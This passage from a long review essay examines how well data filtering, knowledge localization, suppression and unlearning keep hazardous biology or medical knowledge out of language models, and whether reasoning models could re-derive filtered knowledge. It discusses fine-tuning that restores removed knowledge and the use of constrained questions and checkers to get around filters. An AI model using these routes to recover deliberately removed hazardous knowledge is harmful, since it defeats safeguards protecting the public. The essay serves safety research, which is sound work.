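*C*′ ≈ (4 × 10²⁰) / 7,000 ≈ 6 × 10¹⁶ operations.

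At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, training computation grows with the square of model size. The square root of 7,000 is about 84, so the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model 84 times smaller, with around 22 million parameters. Filtering whole documents gave a slowdown of only about 30 times, which corresponds to an unfiltered model with around 330 million parameters.

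The figure of 7,000, unlike the figure of 30, seems to rely on extrapolating the unfiltered curve, so it is probably rougher than it looks. By the same arithmetic, the smallest model in the series, with 61 million parameters, took about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations to train. The matching point for the largest filtered model is well below that.

The slowdown also grew with model size. In both series, loss on medical text fell roughly as a power of the computation used, but it fell more slowly for the filtered models. Write the unfiltered loss as *aC*^(−α) and the filtered loss as *bC*^(−β), with β smaller than α. Setting the two losses equal gives

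*a*(*C*′)^(−α) = *bC*^(−β),

and solving for *C*′ shows that

*C* / *C*′ is proportional to *C*^(1 − β/α).

If β were half of α, for example, training with 100 times more computation would make the slowdown 10 times larger. This would be very good news for filtering if it continued, though Rathi and Radford say the trend might reverse in much larger models. Even with a growing slowdown, filtered models still get better at medicine as they grow, but more slowly than unfiltered ones.

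Loss on medical text is also a poor measure of reasoning. The 1.8-billion-parameter model predicts medical articles only as well as a tiny model would, but it performs as expected for its size on everything else. A much stronger model might predict the wording of a medical article badly and still work out its conclusion.

How well the method would work elsewhere depends partly on the classifier's accuracy and on when filtering starts. When the researchers deliberately flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing anything remotely suspicious, but the model then loses some of its other knowledge. Filtering only the later part of training worked far less well than filtering from the start, so a developer can't save money by cleaning just the last batch of text.

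### Confining knowledge to a removable part of the model

Filters make mistakes in both directions. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that O'Brien's hazardous-biology classifier catches 98% of the documents in the forget domain, but that only 44% of the documents it flags belong there. They also worry about the documents that slip through. Recent work on data poisoning found that the number of documents an attacker must plant in a corpus to influence a model stays about the same as models and corpora grow. If documents missed by a filter behave like planted ones, bigger models will need more accurate filters. That is hard to reconcile with a compute slowdown that grows with model size even when the filter is imperfect.

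Shilov and colleagues tested an alternative to filtering called knowledge localization, which leaves the risky documents in the corpus and controls which weights learn from them. In their main experiment, they reserved a small part of every layer for biology. Training on documents labeled "biology" adjusted only the reserved weights. For a sample of other documents, they switched those weights off so that the model learned to manage without them. The rest of the corpus trained the whole model as usual. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero, which removed most of the model's biology knowledge.

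The method handles mislabelled documents better than filtering does. Once the reserved weights predict biology well, an unlabelled biology passage mostly adjusts those same weights, so deleting them at the end also removes most of what the passage taught. Shilov and colleagues measured this with a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the forget domain. They left 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. The finished model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. An ordinary filter that missed the same documents would have let the model learn from all of them. The leaked share shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, although even the largest of these is tiny.

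They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, where biology makes up 3.7% of the text. They compared localization with a filter that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Localization left the model with less knowledge of biology than either filter did, and more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. Keeping that neighbouring knowledge is normally an advantage, but a model might also use it to re-derive biology. Localization needed 5 or 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

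Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a successor to this method that the company developed with the research firm AE Studio. It adds a separate removable module for each risky subject. The test used four modules, covering virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. Since a developer can keep or delete each one, a single training run produces 16 models. A trusted laboratory could get a version with virology while the public gets one without it. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Anthropic has not used the method in any of its Claude models and isn't sure it ever will. It also warns that some risky knowledge may be so entangled with general knowledge that neither modules nor filters can separate the two cleanly.

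### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

Filtering leaves a gap in the corpus but does nothing to discourage the model from filling it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to do both. They first removed the documents with the most medical content, up to 20% of the corpus. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, adjusting the weights to make the real next word less likely. Gradient ascent has a reputation for badly damaging a model's other abilities when applied after training, but here the ordinary steps in between seem to have repaired most of the damage. General knowledge hardly suffered, while biology suffered more, though less than medicine.

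Glarou and Jaggi measured how much medical text each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on articles from PubMed, a database of medical research. With suppression, the smallest model, at 113 million parameters, needed 3 times as much text as with filtering alone. The ratio rose to 4 at 224 million parameters, 13.5 at 521 million and just over 20 at 1.03 billion. With RMU unlearning after training, the ratio was about 1.4 at every size.

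In the largest model, fine-tuning needed only 0.10 million tokens to undo filtering alone and 2.09 million, about 0.01% of the pretraining text, to undo suppression. At first sight, these numbers are hard to reconcile with those from the other experiments.

| Study | Largest model in the comparison | Forget domain | Fine-tuning text and its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Risky biology | Filtered models still resistant after 305 million tokens |
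| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million parameters | Biology on Wikipedia | Knowledge back after 92 million tokens with localization, 85 or 92 million with filtering, 13 million with unlearning |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion parameters | Medicine | Unfiltered level reached after 2.09 million tokens with suppression, 0.10 million with filtering, 0.15 million with unlearning |

Filtering alone withstood 305 million tokens of fine-tuning in one experiment but failed after 100,000 in another, probably because the researchers measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues counted correct answers to questions. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted PubMed articles, and compared it with an unfiltered model that had trained on educational web pages. A model can improve a lot on that measure by learning the style of PubMed articles without learning much medicine. Even after the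 suppressed model had caught up on PubMed text, it did worse on medical questions than a model with filtering alone and the same fine-tuning.

Shilov and colleagues both trained and tested their models on Wikipedia, so the models had no new style to learn. The corpus held about 137 million tokens of biology. Relearning the subject after filtering took 85 to 92 million tokens, well over half the amount needed to teach it originally. This is probably the fairest of the three comparisons, and it suggests that a filtered model has to learn the subject again. After unlearning, 13 million tokens were enough, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

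### What developers say they filter

Companies usually publish a system card or model card when they release a model, reporting on its training, abilities and safety tests. Some of these cards mention filtering, and the most specific come from open-weight releases. OpenAI's card for gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models from August 2025, reports that the company filtered the pretraining text for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", using filters built for GPT-4o, an earlier closed model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's study of how dangerous malicious users could make gpt-oss, adds that the company cut several biology datasets roughly in half.

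Halving a dataset is a much weaker intervention than filtering it, because it only halves the number of times each fact appears. That could matter for a fact that appears 50 times, but hardly for one that appears 5,000 times.

The cards for closed models are vaguer about filtering. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) mentions filtering to reduce personal information, and classifiers that help keep out harmful or sensitive material such as sexual content involving minors. Its section on training data names no scientific subject, although OpenAI treats the model as highly capable in biology and chemistry. The wording nearly matches that of OpenAI's card for GPT-5 a year earlier. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 lists only "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification".

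According to that card, Fable 5, the public model, has the same weights as Mythos 5, which only selected partners can use. Fable 5 has additional safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Because the two models share weights, these safeguards can't consist of filtering the pretraining text. Anthropic may also have filtered the corpus used to train both models, but the card doesn't specify the subject or amount of any text removed.

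O'Brien and colleagues looked at several developers' public statements in 2025 and found that none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, calls the companies "incredibly secretive" and attributes this to competition and worries about copyright. So nobody outside these companies can tell whether filtering has kept any leading model ignorant of anything.

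Companies with closed models also have less reason to filter. They can block dangerous questions and answers while the model is running, and filtering would make their models less useful to customers such as virologists with legitimate questions. If filtering were the only way to remove virology knowledge, selling one model with it and another without it would require two full training runs, which Anthropic considers too expensive for its largest models.

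### No test with a strong reasoner

None of these experiments used a model that reasons as well as the leading models of 2026. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions. The researchers scored them on which answer each model assigned the highest probability, without letting it reason first. Most of the other results are measurements of loss, which don't involve asking the model questions. Rathi and Radford did let their models answer freely, but a model with 1.8 billion parameters called a bone cyst a bacterium, and a model that weak won't reconstruct medicine from first principles.

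These filtered models lacked the reinforcement learning that leading models have had, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI says it used this method to teach GPT-5.6 to produce a long chain of thought, try different strategies and recognise its own mistakes, which are the skills a model needs to re-derive missing knowledge. A score near chance shows that a filtered model has not stored the answer, but not that a better reasoner with the same gap in its training would be unable to find it.

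The filtered corpora still contained much that a model could reason from. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in ordinary biology and chemistry, and Rathi and Radford found only a slight loss in biology. But many of the test questions seem to concern facts that somebody had to discover in a laboratory because reasoning alone could not establish them. None of the papers seems to have sorted its questions by whether a clever reader could work out the answer from the remaining text. Without that sorting, even a frontier model's score would be hard to interpret.

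A proper test would give a very large filtered model the same reasoning training as a leading model, then test it separately on derivable and contingent questions, without a search tool. Biderman says in Fortune that even the existing research is too expensive and slow for most universities and nonprofit groups. The companies that could afford such a test have not published one.

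## 2025 and 2026: the case that language models cannot innovate, and the replies

No published test shows how well a strong reasoner can recover knowledge filtered from its training data, so people have tried to settle the question by argument. Several researchers hold that language models can't come up with new ideas. If they are right, a filter could remain effective for a very long time, because whoever first discovered the missing knowledge probably needed at least one new idea.

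### Models trained to give the expected answer

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made an early version of the argument in March 2025. He was replying to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had predicted that AI would fit a century of discoveries into five or ten years. In *The Einstein AI model*, Wolf reasons roughly as follows:

1. Developers train and test models on questions whose answers people already know.
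2. The discoveries that matter most come from asking a question nobody had asked, or from rejecting what all the textbooks agree on, as Copernicus did.
3. Practice at giving the expected answer doesn't teach a system to do either.

Wolf concludes that on current trends, AI will give us "yes-men on servers" and no Einsteins. He draws on his own experience as a straight-A student who could predict the exam questions but found, as a doctoral student, that he couldn't invent anything that wasn't already in a book.

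The argument depends mostly on its third premise, and the evidence for that premise is thin. Wolf's career is one case, and a language model, unlike a person who is good at exams, has been trained on many arguments against received opinion. It learns to predict the sentences of Copernicus and many lesser dissenters too. The conclusion is also milder than the phrase about yes-men suggests, since Wolf expects models to keep repeating accepted views only until somebody finds a way to reward them for contradicting what they have learned.

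One of his examples fits the argument badly. He credits Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier with seeing that CRISPR, a bacterial immune system, could be used to edit genes. They did see that, but boldness wouldn't have got them far without their experiments, which showed that one of the system's proteins cuts DNA wherever a short piece of RNA directs it.

Wolf also discusses move 37, a strange and very strong move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He calls it a straight-A student's answer because the rules of Go already defined the problem, and he says the equivalent of Einstein's work would be inventing Go. He repeated the comparison in remarks that Fortune (2025) reported in June, adding that discovery calls for the most interesting answer, which is rarely the most likely one.

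Someone trying to recover filtered knowledge doesn't need to do anything as original as inventing Go, because they already know what to ask. By Wolf's standard, then, re-derivation is mostly work for a good student. He expected models to become very good students, and to produce at least one proof more elegant than any by the best mathematicians. To find out whether they could do more, he suggested testing a model on a recent discovery it hadn't read about. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind later proposed a similar test using relativity.

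### Zahavy's "LLMs can't jump"

Tom Zahavy works at Google DeepMind, where he helped build AlphaProof, a system that proves theorems in a formal language. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) goes further than Wolf and argues that language models are structurally incapable of one kind of reasoning that science needs.

He starts from three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished. In the example of the gardener who finds chewed lettuce, the rule is that slugs chew lettuce, the case is that slugs were in the garden last night, and the result is that the lettuce is chewed.

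- Deduction goes from the rule and the case to the result. Slugs chew lettuce and slugs were there, so the lettuce will be chewed.
- Induction goes from cases and results to the rule. After enough nights with slugs and mornings with chewed lettuce, the gardener concludes that slugs chew lettuce.
- Abduction goes from the rule and the result to the case. The lettuce is chewed, so there were probably slugs.

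Only deduction guarantees its conclusion. A rabbit might have eaten the lettuce.

Zahavy thinks models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction. He divides abduction into two kinds, according to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*. The ordinary kind picks the most plausible of several known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease, and he accepts that models can do this. The hard kind invents an explanation for which no linguistic template exists, meaning roughly that nobody has written anything like it yet, as a gardener who had never heard of slugs would have to do to explain the damage they cause.

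His case study is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity.

1. Einstein built the theory on new premises, chiefly the equivalence principle, which holds that gravity and acceleration have the same effects inside a small closed space.
2. He couldn't have reached this principle by induction, because Newton's theory already fitted the data almost perfectly.
3. He couldn't have deduced it, because it was a premise.
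4. He reached it by imagining physical sensations, such as those of a man falling off a roof or a physicist in an accelerating lift.
5. Language models have no physical sensations to draw on.

Zahavy concludes that a language model couldn't have taken this step, which he calls the jump. He hopes an AI able to act inside a realistic simulated world might manage it.

Two measurements illustrate the second premise. Physicists had confirmed to about one part in a billion that the mass which resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity pulls on. The one known anomaly was in the orbit of Mercury, which slowly turns. Newtonian calculations left 43 seconds of arc per century of this turning unexplained. Mercury circles the sun about 415 times a century, or 538 million seconds of arc, so the prediction was off by one part in 12.5 million. Astronomers blamed an unseen planet they named Vulcan.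 Zahavy argues that models learn by reducing prediction error, and Newtonian physics left hardly any to reduce.

He concedes a lot about the work on either side of the jump. A model could plausibly notice that Maxwell's equations for light clash with Newton's absolute time. Given the physical assumptions Einstein had in 1915, it could plausibly derive the whole theory and then the orbit of Mercury. That last derivation ends in a formula for how far an orbit turns on each trip round the sun,

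6π*GM* / (*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²)),

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the sun's mass, *c* the speed of light, *a* half the long axis of the orbit and *e* its eccentricity. For Mercury this comes to 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians, and 415 such turns make the missing 43 seconds of arc.

A model might even have reached general relativity sooner than Einstein did. Around 1913 his friend Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations, but he and Einstein dropped them because they mistakenly thought the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity. It took two years to find the error. Zahavy thinks current systems could catch such a mistake by trying different subsets of the assumptions.

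### How large the jump was

The lack of prediction error matters less than Zahavy suggests. Developers use prediction error to adjust a model's weights during training, but a trained model can read about a puzzle and reason about it however small the error is. Physicists before Einstein had written about Mercury's orbit and about the equality of inertial and gravitational mass, which Newton's theory does not explain.

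Part of the equivalence principle follows from that equality by algebra. Write *m*ᵢ for the mass that resists acceleration and *m*₉ for the mass that gravity pulls on. Near the ground, an object at height *x* with some other force *F* acting on it obeys

*m*ᵢ*x*″ = *F* − *m*₉*g*,

where *x*″ is its acceleration and *g* the strength of gravity. In a lift far out in space that accelerates upwards at a rate *a*, the same object, measured from the floor, obeys

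*m*ᵢ*x*″ = *F* − *m*ᵢ*a*.

If the two masses are equal and *a* = *g*, these are the same equation. The passenger cannot use springs or falling weights to find out which situation he is in. Anyone who thinks of comparing the two situations can get this far without imagining how either feels. Einstein then assumed that the same holds for every experiment, including those with light. Light crossing the accelerating lift would seem to curve towards the floor, so gravity must bend light too. The algebra doesn't force that generalisation, but it makes Einstein's leap shorter than the phrase "no linguistic template" implies, although this is much easier to see in hindsight.

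Others have questioned whether the jump needs a body. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes a public reply to Zahavy by Yong Zheng-Xin, who points out that the physicist Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations largely by deduction. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum field theory and supposed that a massless particle with a certain spin carries gravity. Einstein couldn't have done this in 1915, because quantum field theory didn't exist yet. Feynman also knew which equations he was trying to reach. But a filtered model's position is closer to Feynman's than to Einstein's, because unless the filter is very broad, the corpus still contains much of what science learned after the missing discovery.

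Balani and Panda's own example is Max Planck, who assumed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with light only in lumps of size *hν*, where *ν* is the light's frequency and *h* a constant. No bodily experience suggests such a thing. Classical physics gives light of every frequency in a hot oven the same average energy, *kT*, where *T* is the temperature and *k* another constant. There is no highest frequency, so the total is infinite. With Planck's lumps the average becomes

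*hν* / (*e*^(*hν*/*kT*) − 1).

When *hν* is a hundredth of *kT*, this is 99.5% of the classical value. When *hν* is ten times *kT*, it is about 0.05%, and the total stays finite.

They still think language models face a limit. A physicist can't accept an infinite answer, they argue, but a model uses no more energy on a wrong answer than on a right one, so nothing forces it to give up a bad theory. As evidence, they cite tests of Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model was about equally uncertain of its next word on easy and hard physics problems, although the largest solved all the easy ones but only 17% of the hardest.

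The history behind this argument is shaky. By most historians' accounts, Planck first found his formula by fitting new measurements, and the infinite total played little part. He then spent several weeks looking for assumptions that would yield the formula, so he too knew what result he was trying to reach. The argument about energy isn't convincing either. A wrong answer may use no extra electricity, but it earns less reward in reinforcement learning, and in use a failed test or an error message becomes part of the text the model reads next. Balani and Panda haven't tested their idea, and they limit it to the physical sciences.

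Zahavy likewise limits his proposal about simulated worlds to physical science. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) asks his question about mathematics, and argues that none of Peirce's three kinds of inference explains by itself where new mathematical content comes from.

### Recombination and selection

Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body*, makes a narrower claim than Yong. He argues that some new ideas come from noticing that two things with different names are the same. He describes an AI model that looked at a figure from a theory of gravitational memory, the lasting mark that gravitational waves leave behind. The model proposed that the central mathematical structure was equivalent to one cosmologists use to map mass from distorted images of galaxies, then checked the mathematics and confirmed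 the match. Balani and Panda think the equivalence principle may itself be an idea of this sort, since it treats two kinds of mass as one quantity.

Farmer wants to automate this kind of discovery, which consists of recombination followed by selection. A system would generate candidate matches between fields, try hard to refute each one, and report only those that survive. He presents the episode as a single case, which can show that such discovery is possible but not how often models manage it.

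Zahavy had already considered recombination and judged it insufficient for innovation. He writes that the AI Scientist, an automated research system from the company Sakana, only recombines existing concepts. It is hard to settle whether human scientists ever do more than that. The answer makes little difference to filtering, provided the concepts needed to reconstruct the removed knowledge are still in the corpus.

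### A test of abandoning the obvious answer

A model that offers a hypothesis may be repeating one from its training data. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) avoids this problem by using abstract puzzles written in invented words. In the simplest puzzle, in essence, a box holds an unknown number of tokens, one of them marked. A shuffle leaves the marked token in place, and doing the shuffle twice puts every token back where it started. How many tokens are there?

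Without further information, the natural answer is one token. Now suppose that the shuffle has to move something and that there are at most three tokens. A single token would stay in place, and with two, the unmarked one would have nowhere to go. So there are three tokens, and the shuffle swaps the two unmarked ones.

Shi and colleagues gave fourteen models such puzzles with and without the extra conditions. On one family of puzzles, three commercial models (GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) gave the default answer in 106 of 108 trials without the conditions and the correct new answer in 159 of 162 trials with them. Across all the models, only one of 13,300 answers gave the default after the conditions had ruled it out.

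A model can drop the default and still fail to find the right answer, though. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, two older models that answer without a chain of thought, broke one of the rules in 2,385 of 2,416 answers. Sun and Saparov, whose 2025 benchmark Balani and Panda cite, found a related weakness. The models they tested proposed good hypotheses about simple invented worlds but much worse ones as the worlds grew more complex.

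This is good evidence against the idea that models always fall back on the expected answer. It provides little evidence about Zahavy's jump, because the experimenters supplied the conditions. No model had to work out for itself that it had to reject the obvious answer, and Shi and colleagues leave that for future work.

### The Novelty Horizon

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, make the most formal case. Their main premise is that a language model can only interpolate, which means filling in between things it has read. They define a Novelty Horizon for each model and place a task beyond it if at least one of these conditions holds:

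- The answer lies outside the convex hull of the training data.
- The task needs causal reasoning that the model's learned correlations don't contain.
- The task concerns something that became known only after the training data ends.

Scientific discovery, they argue, lies beyond the horizon, and neither larger models nor better prompts can take a model across it.

The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages. If the points are nails in a board, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for red things and 0 for blue ones, and the second is 1 for balls and 0 for cubes. If a model has seen only a blue cube at (0, 0), a red cube at (1, 0) and a blue ball at (0, 1), the hull is the triangle with those corners. A red ball is at (1, 1), outside the triangle, so under the first condition the model could not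 produce one. The same is true for any number of yes-or-no features, because no combination of them is an average of other combinations.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that when data have more than about 100 dimensions, new examples almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training examples. If neural networks could not work outside that hull, they would fail at nearly everything.

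Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, answered that inside a network, most new examples do lie in the hull by the last hidden layer. But he also found that an example's closeness to the training data predicted accuracy better than whether it lay in the hull. This gives the Novelty Horizon some support, since networks do better on examples close to their training data, but it doesn't show that there is a line beyond which they must fail.

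The second condition is hard to apply because the only way to find out what causal reasoning a model has learned is to see which tasks it fails. The third is too strict. If no one has ever multiplied two particular 30-digit numbers, their product lies beyond the horizon of every existing model, yet a model that can write out long multiplication can find it. The third condition is sound for contingent facts, such as next year's election results, but it fails for knowledge that can be derived, as the AI proofs of open conjectures in 2026 also show.

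Kimuya and colleagues tested their idea on a short circuit with diodes that limit the voltage. They asked GPT-5.2 to write a program that simulates the measurements, first from only the nominal voltages and currents, then from the full experimental procedure. In the second version, the simulated voltages all stayed below 0.3 volts, while the measured ones were all higher. This was the model's mistake, since it had the circuit diagram and the part numbers.

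The finding they stress most is weaker. In the simulated data, resistance equalled voltage divided by current to within rounding error, while in the real data the two differed by about 0.006 ohms. They attribute the difference to measurement noise that the model failed to reproduce. But they also say the recorded resistance was calculated from the measured voltage and current. It would then equal their ratio however noisy the measurements were, so noise can't explain the gap. Their own law for the circuit also fits the real measurements slightly worse than a flat line at the average does.

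A particular sensor's noise is contingent knowledge, and the model couldn't take a reading, compare it with its guess and try again. An electrician who had to make up ten minutes of readings without measuring the circuit would probably get them wrong too.

### What search and feedback add

Kimuya and colleagues expect that giving a model a physics simulator would help with familiar circuits but not where the governing equations are unknown. They also say a model that relies on a simulator would no longer be a pure language model. That may be true, but the distinction doesn't matter to someone trying to get around a filter.

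A limit on what a model is likely to write isn't a limit on what it can find. Suppose a proof needs five steps, and the model gets each step right once in 100 tries. If nothing can be checked until the proof is complete, it will take about

100⁵ = 10,000,000,000

attempts to get one right. If a checker can confirm each step as it comes, five searches of about 100 tries are enough, or 500 in all. The training data largely determine the figure of one in 100, and a filter lowers it. If it falls low enough, the search becomes hopeless even with a checker. But the cost rises gradually as the odds get worse, and for a long argument the presence of a checker can matter far more than a modest change in those odds.

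Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks builds this loop into training. A program rewards the attempts that pass, so the model learns from its own successes as well as from human text. Zahavy reports that AlphaProof, which combined this kind of training with practice on invented variations of the problem it was trying to solve, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. Another DeepMind system, AlphaEvolve, has a language model propose programs and keeps those that score best on an automatic test. Shi and colleagues cite AlphaEvolve as evidence relevant to the dispute over the jump.

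Zahavy answers that these systems work within fixed rules and need a score to improve, while Einstein had neither a theorem to prove nor a score. This is a fair objection to calling them Einsteins. But a user who wants to recover a filtered result often has something to check the model's answers against, at least where the result can be derived or verified.

Another reply is that supposed limits keep disappearing as models are scaled up. It relies more on extrapolating a trend than on an argument, but the trend is real. Zahavy cited 2024 papers on models' trouble with basic arithmetic to show how far they were from inventing physics. He also named the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver infers a hidden rule from a few examples, as a test of the logical part of abduction, and scores on the newest version rose steeply during 2026. Some apparent limits only reflect how much a model is allowed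 to write. When Shi and colleagues raised the maximum from 12,000 to 18,000 tokens per puzzle for four models, correct answers rose from 177 to 353 out of 432. These results don't prove that the next limit will fall too, but they are a reason to distrust claims that models are "structurally incapable" of something.

### Restoring knowledge and originating it

Wolf and Zahavy ask whether a model could start a scientific revolution. Recovering filtered knowledge is a different task, and usually a much easier one if the knowledge can be derived.

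Suppose a filter removed every mention of baking powder. A user could ask the model for a dry, edible powder that makes dough rise without yeast. The remaining chemistry is enough to find one, because acids release carbon dioxide from sodium bicarbonate. Cream of tartar is a mild, edible acid that comes as a dry powder. One molecule of it reacts with one of bicarbonate, and their molecular weights are 188 and 84. So the mixture needs

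188 / 84 ≈ 2.2

grams of cream of tartar for each gram of bicarbonate. Home recipes use roughly two to one. Alfred Bird, who made one of the first baking powders in the 1840s, had to think of replacing yeast with a powder in the first place. Here the user has supplied that idea in the question.

A question like this implies that an answer exists, which discoverers usually can't be sure of, and lists conditions the answer has to meet. The models had much the same advantages in Shi and colleagues' puzzles. The conditions also let the model or the user reject bad candidates early, and early rejection is what reduced the number of attempts from ten billion to 500.

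We can read Zahavy's concession the same way. By his account, a model could plausibly restore the equations of general relativity if a filter removed them but left the equivalence principle and the geometry of curved space. If the filter also removed the principle, the model would have to make the jump or find a way around it, as Feynman did. So even if Zahavy is entirely right, his argument is a reason to trust only filters broad enough to remove the premises.

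However, recovering filtered knowledge can be at least as hard as discovering it. Einstein could use centuries of measurements showing that inertial and gravitational mass are equal, and Planck had fresh data on heat radiation. A broad filter may remove such data, leaving the model with less to reason from than they had.

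## 2025 and 2026: asking models to reinvent algorithms they were made to forget

One way to avoid the arguments about innovation is to remove a known discovery from a model and see whether the model makes it again. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposed removing the discovery by unlearning. Filtering it out of the corpus and training a new model would remove it more cleanly, but unlearning takes far less compute.

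### The forget-closure

The proposal has four steps.

1. Choose a result that a computer can check, such as a theorem or an algorithm.
2. Work out its forget-closure, which is the result together with everything that leads to it. This includes other wordings, proofs, the smaller results that the proofs rely on, and longer chains of reasoning that end in the same place.
3. Unlearn the whole closure. Then look for leftovers by asking reworded questions, examining the model's activations, and testing whether a little fine-tuning brings the result back.
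4. Give the model only permitted axioms and tools, ask it to derive the result, and let an outside checker judge the answer. For a theorem, the checker could be Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. For an algorithm, it could be a set of hidden tests.

Yang suggested starting with a theorem of moderate difficulty and a well-known method for searching text, but ran no experiments. He expected even small trials to show decisively either that a model had constructed the knowledge or that it had reached a limit. This only works if the experimenter sets the closure's boundary correctly, which is hard even for a very simple theorem.

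Take Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. Euclid's proof starts with any finite list of primes, multiplies them together and adds 1. For the first six primes this gives

2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 = 30,031.

Dividing 30,031 by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1. But every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, so some prime must be missing from the list. (30,031 = 59 × 509, and neither of these primes is on the list.) The same argument works for any finite list of primes, so no such list is complete.

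Suppose the closure contains only the theorem, its paraphrases and this proof. The model would still retain Bertrand's postulate, which says that for every whole number *n* above 1 there is a prime between *n* and 2*n*. So there is a prime between 2 and 4, another between 4 and 8, and so on forever. A model that wrote this down would have "re-derived" Euclid's theorem in one line. Euler's result that 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + … grows without limit also implies the theorem, because a finite list of primes would have a finite sum. Mathematicians know at least 200 proofs, and the closure would have to block all of them. The same results would have to be removed from the checker, since Lean's main library includes Euclid's theorem and any proof could cite it.

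If the closure includes everything those proofs use, the model loses the fact that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, and probably a lot of arithmetic. It can no longer prove Euclid's theorem, but Euclid couldn't have proved it without those facts either.

Wu and colleagues require a deletion to leave nothing in the model that implies the theorem, so no one could re-derive it from what remains. But Yang's test needs the theorem to stay derivable, though not too easily, and I know of no rule for how many steps the derivation must take.

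Even simple family relations rarely have one right closure. Wu and colleagues found that more than half of their invented facts had between 6 and 17 minimal sets of facts to delete, each enough to block the deduction. Finding the supporting facts is also hard. Wang and colleagues searched Gemma 4 31B for chains of facts supporting 100 relations between Harry Potter characters and found 1,376 valid chains, about half as many as they could find in a graph built from the books. When they unlearned every supporting fact they had found, two of their five unlearning methods cut the model's score on a general reasoning test from 0.81 to zero. The same two methods did little harm when used to remove only the target facts, so an oversized closure can destroy the ability the test is meant to measure.

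### Twenty algorithms

Zhao, Luo and colleagues independently had the same idea and carried it out in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026). The first version, from April 2026, covered ten algorithms, and a revision that autumn covered twenty. The revision used three open-weight models: Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters and two variants of Qwen3 with 4 billion, only one of which writes a long chain of thought. They made the models unlearn one algorithm at a time and did not remove related algorithms, so their closures were small.

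To train a model to act as if it had never heard of an algorithm, the researchers replaced the algorithm's name with a random string in questions about it and collected answers in which the model didn't recognize the name. They then put the real name back and fine-tuned the model on about 3,000 of these question-and-answer pairs.

The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 40 to 60 questions, some naming the algorithm and others only describing the problem it solves. A second language model judged the answers and rewarded only readable ones that revealed no knowledge of the algorithm. The researchers began each answer with a statement that the model remembered the algorithm, so that it couldn't earn the reward just by opening with a refusal. They also kept training it on ordinary mathematics and code to preserve its other abilities. In the April version, the models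 showed no knowledge of the algorithm in 96% to nearly 100% of test answers, on average.

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the unlearned model could reinvent the algorithm. They described a problem, set a limit on the running time and asked for a new method. They wrote eight versions of each problem and ran 128 trials at each of three hint levels, with up to 20 rounds per trial. The model could run code during the trial. When a submission failed, a verifier explained what was wrong. The verifier was normally the same unlearned model, instructed not to reveal a solution.

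A program had to give the right output on every test and run about as fast as a reference program. The researchers also read every program that passed. One of Gemma's programs sampled up to 64 entries from a list to find the value that fills more than half of it. This nearly always works, but the task required a method that always does, so they didn't count it.

Without hints, only 11 of the 20 algorithms were recovered by at least one model. Difficulty seems to explain most of the pattern. Zhao and colleagues took difficulty ratings from Luogu, a website where people practise programming. All 11 recovered algorithms were among the 12 with low ratings. No model recovered any of the 6 with higher ratings or the 2 with no rating.

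Before unlearning, Gemma and the Qwen model with a chain of thought each solved every one of the six hard algorithms in at least 42% of trials, so they hadn't simply been too weak to program them. But Qwen scored zero on Strassen's algorithm, one of the unrated pair, even before unlearning, so its failure on that algorithm afterward is not evidence about reinvention.

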